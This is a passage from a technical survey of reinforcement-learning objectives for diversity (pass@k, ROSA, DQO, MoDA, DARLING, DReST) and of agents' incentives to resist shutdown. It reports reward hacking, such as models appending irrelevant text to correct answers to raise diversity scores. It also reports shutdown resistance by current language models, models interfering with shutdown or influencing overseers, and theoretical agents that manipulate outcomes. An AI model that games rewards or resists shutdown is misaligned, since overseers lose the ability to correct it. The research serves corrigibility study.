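| A 60% of the time | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| A first, then B | 0.60 | 1.00 |

A model that answers A 60% of the time gives the same answer twice in 52% of cases, which wastes the second try. A coordinated pair of tries never repeats an answer, and its first try can be just as likely to succeed.

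### Success within k tries

Programming and maths problems often come with an automatic check, so a system can generate k answers and keep one that passes. If p is the chance that a single answer passes, the chance that at least one of k does is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) points out that developers commonly test models using pass@k but train them for a single attempt. Some researchers have responded by optimising pass@k directly, and others by adjusting the credit each answer receives. The paper shows that the two approaches are equivalent. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) studies a version of pass@k for graded scores, in which the best of K answers sets the reward.

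*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains why training on pass@k can lower pass@1. The two objectives never conflict on a single prompt, because raising the success rate p raises both. But pass@k gives each prompt's gradient a weight of k(1 − p)^(k−1). With ten tries, this weight is 6.3 for a prompt with a 5% success rate and 0.02 for one with a 50% success rate. If learning the hard prompts makes the model worse at the others, the extra weight can lower average pass@1.

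In the two-answer example, suppose the model can't tell two kinds of problem apart, and A is the right answer to 60% of the problems and B to the rest. If the model currently answers A 90% of the time, the weights for two tries are 0.2 for problems where A is right and 1.8 for problems where B is right. Multiplied by each kind's share of the problems, these become 0.12 and 0.72, so training shifts the model towards B. By the time it answers A 60% of the time, success with two tries has risen from 0.67 to 0.76, but success with one has fallen from 0.58 to 0.52. Barakat and colleagues note that many systems still depend on the first answer, because extra tries take time and money or there is no reliable way to check the answers.

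Pass@k also doesn't reward variety for its own sake. It depends only on p, so ten copies of one correct proof count as much as ten different correct proofs. If the model in the example learned to tell the two kinds of problem apart, its best policy would give one fixed answer to each kind. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* that a model's solutions became less diverse during pass@k training.

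### Rewards drawn from a distribution

In the example, variety is useful because the model doesn't know which answer is right. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, build this uncertainty into the objective. Their method, ROSA, replaces the single reward function with a probability distribution over reward functions R. Its main version scores a set of n independent answers by

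average over R of [ max R(yᵢ) ]

where the maximum is over the n answers. Under each reward function, an answer earns the amount by which it raises the maximum. If three answers score 7, 9 and 4, the second earns 2 and the others earn nothing. This is the marginal gain from the earlier sections, with answers in place of visits.

Suppose each reward function accepts a different single answer, and answer i is the right one with probability αᵢ. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the best policy gives answer i with probability

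pᵢ = 1 − (m − 1) × αᵢ^(−1/(n−1)) / Σⱼ αⱼ^(−1/(n−1))

The sum covers the m most likely answers, where m is the largest number that keeps every share positive. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the formula gives the following shares.

| Tries, n | Best share for A | Success within n tries | Success with one try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.51 |

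Training a model to succeed at least once in several tries can give unlikely answers zero probability. If three answers have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 of being correct and the model has two independent tries, it has the best chance of success when it samples them with probabilities of 0.84, 0.16 and 0. An entropy bonus, by contrast, gives every possible answer some probability, including very bad ones.

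GX-Chen and colleagues say their method produces diversity without sacrificing expected reward. This is true when all answers are equally likely to be right, but the last column of the table shows that the method lowers expected reward when they are not. Always answering A would succeed on 60% of single tries.

One experiment trained a model on maths problems with four reward functions, each of which accepted correct solutions in a different range of lengths. Standard training produced mostly solutions of 400 to 1,600 characters, while ROSA produced solutions in all four ranges and was just as accurate. In another experiment, eight judges scored each solution, but only six, three or one of them had the right answer, depending on the test, and the learner had no information about which ones. ROSA performed better with the bad judges than standard training or methods that rely on the most pessimistic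 scores. The designer still has to supply the distribution of rewards, and a wrong distribution leads to the wrong mix of answers.

### A set share for each category

A designer may want, for example, film suggestions that are 50% comedies, 30% dramas and 20% thrillers. With two tries, solving the ROSA formula backwards gives reward probabilities of about 0.43, 0.31 and 0.27. These are more even than the target because the best policy favours likely answers more than in proportion to their probabilities.

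The designer could also score the distribution of outputs directly, as in the general-utility objectives described earlier. Suppose the target is 30% vegetarian recipes and the score is −(p − 0.3)², where p is the current share. If p is 0.5, the gradient gives each vegetarian recipe a reward of −0.4, which shrinks to zero as p approaches 0.3.

Meeting a diversity target on average doesn't guarantee variety for any one user, as in the example of the drone that tosses a coin once. The designer therefore has to set the target separately for each prompt or score answers in sets rather than individually.

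### Determinants of similarity

Often no one can list the possible answers in advance, so the designer needs a general measure of how different they are. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, start from a matrix L that contains the similarity of every pair of answers, computed from their embeddings. Their method, DQO, maximises

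Σ r(yᵢ) + α ln det(L + I)

where r(yᵢ) is the quality of answer i, α is the weight on diversity and I is the identity matrix. The full objective also includes a KL penalty.

Each answer has a similarity of 1 with itself, so a single answer has a diversity score of ln 2 = 0.69. A second answer with a completely different meaning adds another 0.69, but an exact copy adds only ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.41. These are twice the information gains from the earlier readings of a quantity with variance 1 and noise variance 1. Without I, two identical answers would have a determinant of zero and a score of minus infinity, which makes training unstable.

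Chen and colleagues describe their objective as an analogue of D-optimal design, which maximises the determinant of the information matrix. They state that this determinant equals that of the similarity matrix, but this is generally false if there are fewer answers than dimensions, because the information matrix then has a determinant of zero. The two determinants are equal once the identity matrix is added to both matrices, so the link holds for the version of the objective they use in training.

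A simpler measure, the average distance between pairs of answers, can be high even if the answers form just two distant clusters. Chen and colleagues compared the two measures by training models to recommend a city to visit, then asking each model 100 times.

| Training | Most frequent recommendations | Different cities |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on single answers | Tokyo 97, New York 3 | 2 |
| Average pairwise distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8 | 4 |
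| Determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19 | 11 |

The determinant did best, though three cities still made up 86% of its recommendations. On GSM8K, DQO raised the rate of success within ten tries from 87.9% to 91.2%, while success on one try barely changed (76.8% to 76.3%). A simpler method that rewards entropy in the choice of words reached 92.6% within ten tries, but it lowered the quality of answers on a general instruction-following task, while DQO improved it.

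The balance between quality and diversity also depends on small details. When Chen and colleagues reduced the weight on I from 1 to 0.1 in the instruction-following task, average quality fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

### Numbered roles

The coordinated pair in the two-answer example succeeded every time because one answer was always A and the other always B. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) makes this kind of coordination possible when the model generates each answer without access to the others. Its method, MoDA, adds one of six role instructions, such as "You are role 1," to the prompt. The model can learn to answer A in role 1 and B in role 2. If the user wants a single answer, the system leaves out the role.

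During training, the model writes one answer in each of six roles. An answer earns a diversity reward proportional to its distance from the most similar of the other five, but only if its quality is above a threshold. The threshold depends on how well the original model answered the same prompt.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and asked it 100 times to name a shade of blue. It gave 40 different shades, up from 18 before training. With step-by-step reasoning turned off, the average distance between answers to open-ended prompts rose from 0.13 to 0.48. The model's average score on seven general tests also rose, from 62.9% to 73.2%. Adding the roles to the untrained model's prompts had a much smaller effect on diversity.

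Other results were weaker. When the task was to propose a new scientific paper, diversity rose only from 0.155 to 0.176 and quality fell slightly. With reasoning turned on, diversity tripled on a novelty test, but the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

### Irrelevant text after a correct answer

A diversity score is a proxy, and a model can raise it without producing a more useful set of answers. Chen and colleagues found this when they trained a model on GSM8K with a quality reward that checked only the final answer. The model learned to solve the problem correctly and then add unrelated text. In one case, it calculated that someone had 110 coins, then continued with an exam question about powers of 5. The correct answer earned the quality reward, and the unrelated text made the response different from the others.

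The researchers tried to fix this by multiplying the diversity score by the similarity between the response and the prompt, so that irrelevant text would score lower. The model then added text that looked related to the prompt. For example, after calculating how long a man named Bobby spends on lunches and breaks, it made up a problem about walking Bobby's dog.

The problem disappeared when a reward model scored the quality of the entire response. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this solution is limited, because developers often prefer to check only the final answer in reasoning tasks. A reward model may also have faults.

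### Credit for correct or good answers only

Hu and colleagues give a diversity bonus only to correct solutions. Their reward is

r + λ × diversity × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0)

These methods measure diversity by comparing the wording or formulas of solutions. They also cap the diversity bonus and reduce its weight λ during training, so that the model explores more at the start than at the end.

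They tested the restriction of the bonus to correct solutions by changing which solutions could earn it. When all solutions or only wrong ones could earn the bonus, responses became extremely long and accuracy fell sharply. Adding a length penalty to the version that rewarded all solutions kept responses short but didn't restore accuracy. Restricting the bonus to correct solutions avoided both problems, and the method averaged 43.1% on six maths tests, compared with 40.7% for a standard method. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, it solved 50% within 32 tries, 6.7 percentage points more than a method that encourages entropy.

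Checking the final answer doesn't prevent the trick that Chen and colleagues found, because a correct answer followed by irrelevant text still passes. The model in Hu and colleagues' experiments apparently didn't learn to exploit this, but their reward doesn't rule it out.

The paper also claims that its bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, based on a theorem about rewards that cancel out over a run. But by the paper's own formula, the diversity of the finished answer remains after the other terms cancel. The bonus therefore changes which correct answers score highest, which it must do to be useful.

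MoDA's quality threshold has a similar role in open-ended tasks without a correct answer. The researchers compared it with a weighted sum of quality and diversity scores. A diversity weight of 1 brought only a modest gain, while weights of 10 and 100 increased diversity but reduced accuracy when the model used its roles. When they rewarded diversity alone, that accuracy collapsed.

MoDA also penalises excessive length, formatting errors and answers in the wrong language. Without the language penalty, the model sometimes mixed languages, which made its answers look different, and quality fell. Each penalty blocks one exploit that the designer already knows about. The length penalty in Hu and colleagues' test shows that blocking one exploit may not be enough.

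### Multiplying quality by diversity

Another approach is to multiply the quality and diversity scores, so that an answer that scores zero for quality gets no reward, however unusual it is. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) uses such a reward in its method, DARLING.

Multiplying correctness by a diversity bonus can favor a model that is sometimes wrong when a question has only one right answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability a and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. If the reward is correctness times the chance that a second answer from the model is different, its average is a(1 − a), which is highest when the model is wrong half the time and zero when it is always right. Adding this product, weighted by λ, to the reward for correctness gives an average of a + λa(1 − a), which is highest when the model is always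 right, as long as λ is at most 1.

When the MoDA researchers trained Qwen3-8B with DARLING, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 84.5% to 77.9% or 63.5%, depending on the training data. The drop fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because correct solutions can still differ in wording.

GX-Chen and colleagues point out that multiplication can also rank policies badly when several answers are right. Suppose A and B are right and C is wrong. A policy that answers A 95% of the time and B 5% of the time is never wrong, but its average product is only 0.095. A policy that answers A and B 40% of the time each and C 20% of the time averages 0.48. An even split between A and B has the highest average product, but before reaching it, training may favour a policy that is wrong 20% of the time.

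He and colleagues use multiplication more selectively in their work on image generators. They subtract the group's average reward from each image's reward, and multiply the difference by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour only if the difference is positive. Bad images therefore keep their full penalty. If nine of ten images are good but identical and the tenth is bad, the good ones earn nothing, but training still moves the model away from the bad one. Among good images, a more distinctive one can still earn more than a better one. An image that beats the average by 0.5 and has a distance of 0.4 earns 0.2, while one that beats it by 1 but has a distance of 0.1 earns 0.1.

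They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to follow complicated prompts, such as ones that specify the number and position of objects.

| Training | Score on the trained task | Diversity | Separate human-preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 21.84 | 9.70 |
| Standard RL, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 15.60 | 6.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity weighting | 0.95 | 19.98 | 8.61 |
| Full GARDO | 0.95 | 24.95 | 9.27 |

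The weighting increased diversity without lowering the score on the trained task. The preference score, which was not part of the training reward, also rose, so the extra variety didn't come from strange or ugly images. The preference score was still slightly below the original model's.

### Rare strategies and false labels

When answers fall into a few known categories, the designer can reward the rare ones. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers*, train a model to solve industrial planning problems with one of three strategies: a general-purpose solver, an exact algorithm written for the problem, or a heuristic search. If N attempts succeed and a fraction p of them use a certain strategy, each of those attempts earns a bonus based on

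−ln p / ln N

One measure of strategy diversity gives each successful attempt a score of −ln p / ln N, where N is the number of successful attempts and p is the share of them that use the same strategy. If six of eight successful attempts use a solver, one uses an exact algorithm and one uses a heuristic, the score is 0.14 for each solver attempt and 1 for each of the other two. The average score over successful attempts is the entropy of the strategy shares divided by ln N.

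The model declares its own strategy, so it could earn the larger bonus by calling a solver and labelling the program a heuristic. Zhang and colleagues therefore check each label against the code and give no diversity bonus to a program with a false label. They also reward unusual running times among programs that use the same strategy. A program could earn that bonus by adding a pointless delay, although they report that the bonus didn't lead to slow programs.

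## Effects on an agent's incentives to continue, gain resources or accept shutdown

An agent can usually collect reward only while it is running, so its objective may give it a reason to stay on, even if no designer intended that. Researchers call such a reason instrumental, because staying on is a means to whatever the objective rewards. More fuel, money or computing power can be useful in the same way. The form of the objective partly determines how strong these reasons are.

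### Rewards on states

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in Markov decision processes with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. Many environments in which the agent can be shut down have these symmetries.

Suppose an agent can accept shutdown and stay off forever, or go to one of three places and stay there. It maximises its average reward over an endless run, so only the final state matters. If a reward function makes "off" the best state, swapping the rewards for "off" and one of the places makes that place best instead. Each reward function that favours shutdown therefore has three counterparts that favour staying on. If every arrangement of the rewards is equally likely, shutdown is best a quarter of the time. With 99 places, it is best 1% of the time. For the same reason, an agent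 with the resources to reach more final states is more likely to be able to reach the best one.

The theorem is about optimal policies, and "most" refers to a count of reward functions, not to how likely a designer is to choose them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that avoiding shutdown is still a long way from causing a catastrophe, which would require agents to regard the complete disempowerment of humanity as necessary for preventing shutdown.

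### Run length and the level of rewards

Subtracting a constant from every step's reward doesn't change how runs of equal length rank, but it can change the best behavior when the agent can affect how long a run lasts. The toy drone earns 6, 3 or 1 per step, so if being off earns 0, it should keep flying. If the designer subtracts 7 from each of these three rewards, every step of flight earns a negative reward while being off still earns 0, so the drone should switch off at once. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a 2016 result of this kind and notes that such an agent is fairly safe but not very useful.

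Discounting can also shorten runs. *ProCredit* (2026), which studies training agents on tasks with many turns, describes a "length tax" in which an extra turn that changes nothing still delays all later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95, one such turn reduces a final reward by 5%. In the paper's experiments, discounting shortened runs at all three levels of difficulty. An agent trained this way has a reason to finish quickly, but it still loses reward if someone stops it before it finishes.

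### Utilities on whole histories

Suppose a designer wants an agent to keep working unless someone asks it to stop. If the state records only whether the agent is on or off, fixed rewards can't express this preference, because "on" would have to be worth more than "off" without a request and less with one. A utility function over whole histories can depend on whether someone made a request, so it can rank both cases correctly.

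In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) uses this point against a 2024 theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under the theorem's conditions, an agent that prefers what happens when its shutdown button stays unpressed will prevent people from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will press it. One condition is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it tampered with the button. Thorstad replies that an agent that respects human wishes would care about tampering with the button after being asked to shut down. The request is also evidence that continuing could do harm.

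But rewarding an agent for complying with shutdown requests can give it an incentive to provoke them. Suppose a run without a request scores 10 and a run that ends with a requested shutdown scores 1. The agent gains 9 by preventing the request. If the designer raises the score for a requested shutdown to 11, the agent gains 1 by provoking a request, perhaps by misbehaving. Only an exact tie removes both incentives, and any change in the agent's prospects breaks the tie. The designer could penalise interference with requests, but would have to define interference. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) counts avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user as resistance, but not avoiding it by satisfying the user.

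Defining utility over histories instead of states can also strengthen an agent's tendency to stay on. Suppose an agent that rejects shutdown then makes three choices with two options each. Staying on leads to eight possible histories and shutting down to one. If the nine utilities are random, shutdown is best one time in nine. With ten choices, it is best one time in 1,025. But if histories also include commands that the agent issues after shutdown, which have no effect, then staying on and shutting down each lead to eight histories and the tendency disappears. The tendency therefore depends on which differences between histories can affect utility.

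### Goals that training produces

Designers don't choose rewards at random, and trained agents don't learn goals at random. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the argument to trained agents in 2023. In their model, as Thorstad describes it, an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to optimal behaviour in the states it visited during training. This leaves rewards in new states unconstrained, so the swapping argument applies to them.

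Thorstad objects that real models generalise. A model that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one, and a model that has learned to honour requests to stop may honour them in new situations. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports Turner's more basic caution that trained policies do not optimise reward. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. Still, the theorems identify an incentive that designers need to rule out, not the probability that a particular trained model has it.

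### Reasons to continue exploring

Diminishing returns change how much an agent gains by continuing. The calculations below are an analysis of perfect optimisers, not experimental results.

Suppose the toy drone has counted the nests in the meadow and the forest, and its operator wants it to land. With summed rewards, ten more steps over the forest would add 60. With a coverage score, continuing would add at most 1, for the nest in the marsh. In general, under a coverage score, continuing can't add more than the score for visiting everything minus the score so far.

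The information gained from each additional reading declines more gradually. At the first of the two measurement sites, going from 100 to 200 readings adds 0.35 nats, and so does going from 1,000 to 2,000. The incentive to take another reading never reaches zero. If the objective subtracts the equivalent of 0.01 nats for each reading, the agent should stop after about 50.

Unexplored territory restores the incentive to stay on and gain resources. If a larger battery would let the drone reach a neighbouring reserve with 500 nests, it could raise its coverage score by staying on and getting the battery. With an endless supply of new sites like the first one, the first reading at each site gains 0.805 nats, so the total grows in proportion to time, as it does with summed rewards. A changing world has a similar effect, as with the roads whose value recovers after each visit.

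Weakening an agent's incentive to resist shutdown helps only if resisting lowers its reward. Otherwise, a single uncounted nest is enough reason to resist. Complementary states make interruption worse for the agent, because it loses the most if stopped when it needs one more atom to complete a valuable combination.

An objective that depends on the share of time spent in each state doesn't always reward a longer run. The runs AB and ABAB both have an entropy of 0.693, so the agent gains nothing by prolonging a balanced run. After ABA, however, the entropy is 0.637, so the agent has a reason to continue for one more step. Counting "off" as a state would reward shutdown, just as counting the wrecked state rewarded breaking the robot.

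### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley proposes removing the agent's preference about run length. Under this condition, called "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST), the agent may prefer one four-step run to another but has no preference between any four-step run and any eight-step run. Here "prefers" means the agent always chooses one option over the other, and "has no preference" means it chooses at random.

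This differs from valuing all lengths equally. A person might choose at random between pistachio ice cream and either mint or mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No single number per flavour can represent these choices, because pistachio would need the same number as both kinds of mint, whose numbers must differ. Such preferences violate completeness, one of the axioms behind additive rewards.

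Outside training, an agent can rarely be certain how long it will run. In Thornley's main example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort resisting it.

| Length of run | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 0 paperclips (10% chance) |
| Two steps | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) |
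| Average | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown here. But whichever of the two lengths the run turns out to have, the agent makes one more paperclip by allowing shutdown. Resisting only changes the odds of the two lengths. Thornley argues that a competent agent with no preference between lengths won't give anything up to change their odds, a property called neutrality, and so would allow shutdown.

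The argument requires that resisting shutdown leaves the agent no better off at any trajectory length and worse off at some length. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, but discusses exceptions. An agent might build a factory on top of the shutdown button because the site is convenient. Surviving after resistance might also be evidence that the agent is powerful. If the agent then expects 10 paperclips instead of 2 in the two-step case, neutrality no longer determines its choice.

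A more worrying exception is "managing the news". Suppose a coin toss decides whether a third step would earn $0 or $3, and operators will probably stop the agent before that step if it would earn $3. Beforehand, the agent could build a robot that resists shutdown only in the $3 case. Among runs that reach the third step, the average total rises from $2.50 to $3.33, while shorter runs still earn $2. A neutral agent therefore builds the robot if it is cheap enough. Thornley replies that this works only if the agent can commit itself in advance, and expects such cases to cause little trouble in practice.

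### The DReST reward

An additive reward never requires an agent to choose at random. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses DReST ("discounted reward for same-length trajectories"), a reward that depends on earlier runs.

The agent repeats the same task several times. Each attempt is a mini-episode and the whole series is a meta-episode. In mini-episode i, collecting a coin of value c earns

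λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier mini-episodes of the same length, and k is the number of possible lengths. The divisor m is the most the agent could collect in a mini-episode of that length. Repeating a length raises N and so lowers the reward. The agent can't tell which mini-episode it is in, so it can't alternate between lengths and has to vary them at random.

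In one of their gridworlds, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses a button. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Ignoring time discounting, m is 2 or 3, so the best run of either length earns 1 before it is multiplied by the λ factor. With λ = 0.9 and two mini-episodes, the factor is 1 in the first mini-episode. In the second, it is 0.9^(1/2) = 0.949 if the agent repeats the run length and 0.9^(−1/2) = 1.054 if it switches. The table gives the expected totals for an agent that always takes the best coin.

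| Share of long runs | Total over 2 mini-episodes | Total over 64 mini-episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.949 | 18.8 |
| 90% | 1.968 | 53.4 |
| 70% | 1.993 | 67.6 |
| 50% | 2.001 | 66.9 |

Thornley and colleagues state a theorem that any policy that maximises the total over two or more mini-episodes chooses all lengths equally often. In the last column, however, a 70/30 split beats an even one, which contradicts the theorem. In a long series, the factor for a rarely chosen length grows very large, so neglecting that length can raise the total. An agent that could count would gain much more by choosing 32 long runs followed by 32 short ones, for a total of about 102.

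Training may still lead to an even split if each update credits a choice only with the reward from its own mini-episode. When the agent chooses long runs 70% of the time, a long run earns 0.57 on average and a short one 2.19, which pushes the agent back towards short runs. This would explain why the flaw in the theorem did not show up in the experiments.

### Results in gridworlds

The experiments use two measures. USEFULNESS is the expected share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of its run. NEUTRALITY is the entropy of the run lengths in bits, so its maximum is 1 when there are two possible lengths.

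Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward in the gridworld above. Each agent's policy was a table of action probabilities. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on gridworlds outside the training set.

| Test | Reward | USEFULNESS | NEUTRALITY |
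|---|---|---|---|
| One gridworld, table | Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| One gridworld, table | DReST | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| New gridworlds, PPO | Ordinary | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| New gridworlds, PPO | DReST | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New gridworlds, A2C | Ordinary | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| New gridworlds, A2C | DReST | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The DReST agents did worse than the ordinary agents on the training gridworlds but better on new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice prevented overfitting.

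In a real task, the designer may not know m. Thornley and colleagues tested this case by leaving out the divisor and making one length's coin up to ten times more or less valuable than the other's. NEUTRALITY stayed above 0.5, but that is a weak standard, since an agent that chooses one length 89% of the time scores 0.5.

### Results in language models

A language model normally can't see its other answers to the same prompt, so it is well suited to a reward that requires random choice. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports using DReST to train two open models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt described a task and offered a better and a worse result for both a short run and a long one. On new tasks, NEUTRALITY rose from 0.009 to 0.998 for Qwen and from 0.709 to 0.999 for Llama, and both models almost always avoided the worse results.

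A harder test measured whether the models would accept lower scores to influence shutdown, a choice they had not seen in training. In one prompt, a speech would score 4 if shutdown came early and 9 if it came late, with a 60% chance of early shutdown. The model could reduce this chance to 30%, but the scores would then fall to 3 and 8. Interfering raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5 but lowers the actual score by 1 whether shutdown comes early or late.

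| Model | Average probability of interfering | Prompts where interfering was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 0.62 | 59% |
| Qwen after DReST | 0.30 | 1% |
| Llama before training | 0.42 | 53% |
| Llama after DReST | 0.23 | 0% |

The training therefore carried over only partly to a new kind of choice. Neutrality requires the agent never to give up score to influence shutdown, and a system that samples its answers from these probabilities would still do so in 23% to 30% of cases. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved the score at every length, so it seems to have learned a cruder rule than neutrality. In an earlier experiment by Cullen and colleagues, a smaller Llama model chose to influence a human overseer in 47% of cases after DReST training, compared with 91% after ordinary training.

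In all these tests, the models picked from written options, so the results don't show what they would do on long tasks with real ways to delay shutdown. Cullen and colleagues plan to test agents that use computers and websites.

It is also unclear how much of the shutdown resistance in current language models is due to preferences about run length. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which 13 models solved maths problems and learned partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got past the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, explaining how to comply eliminated the resistance in three leading models. This suggests that some of the resistance came from unclear instructions, which a different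 reward for run length would not fix.

### The price of neutrality

Thorstad's main objection to DReST is that longer runs are often better for the user. Suppose a short run can collect 1 coin and a long run 100. A neutral agent splits its runs evenly and averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent collects 100. Both have a USEFULNESS of 1, because the measure compares each run only with others of the same length. So the high USEFULNESS scores in the experiments don't show that this loss is small.

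Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes, whether or not they go to jail. This ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley had already answered a similar objection. The reasoning fails for the taxpayer because they prefer to stay out of jail, but a POST agent has no preference between a short run and a long one. This reply defends the agent's consistency but doesn't help a user who cares how long the agent works.

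Thornley also argues that neutral agents can be useful, because the choices they face outside training rarely fix the length of a run. Under some further conditions, such an agent acts as if it can't change the odds of shutdown, so it can make long-term investments. For example, it will give up $1 now for $3 at the next step, even though shutdown might come first.

The same disregard for the odds of shutdown can make a neutral agent reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and earns another $100 if it is still running at the next step. Stealing leads to shutdown 99% of the time and working only 1% of the time, so the expected totals are $3 for stealing and $100 for working. A neutral agent steals, because stealing pays $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down. Thornley accepts this as a drawback, but replies that the agent won't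 resist shutdown, so its operators can retrain it to value honesty. That is a good answer for mistakes that people can notice and undo, but not for those that cause permanent damage before anyone can stop the agent.
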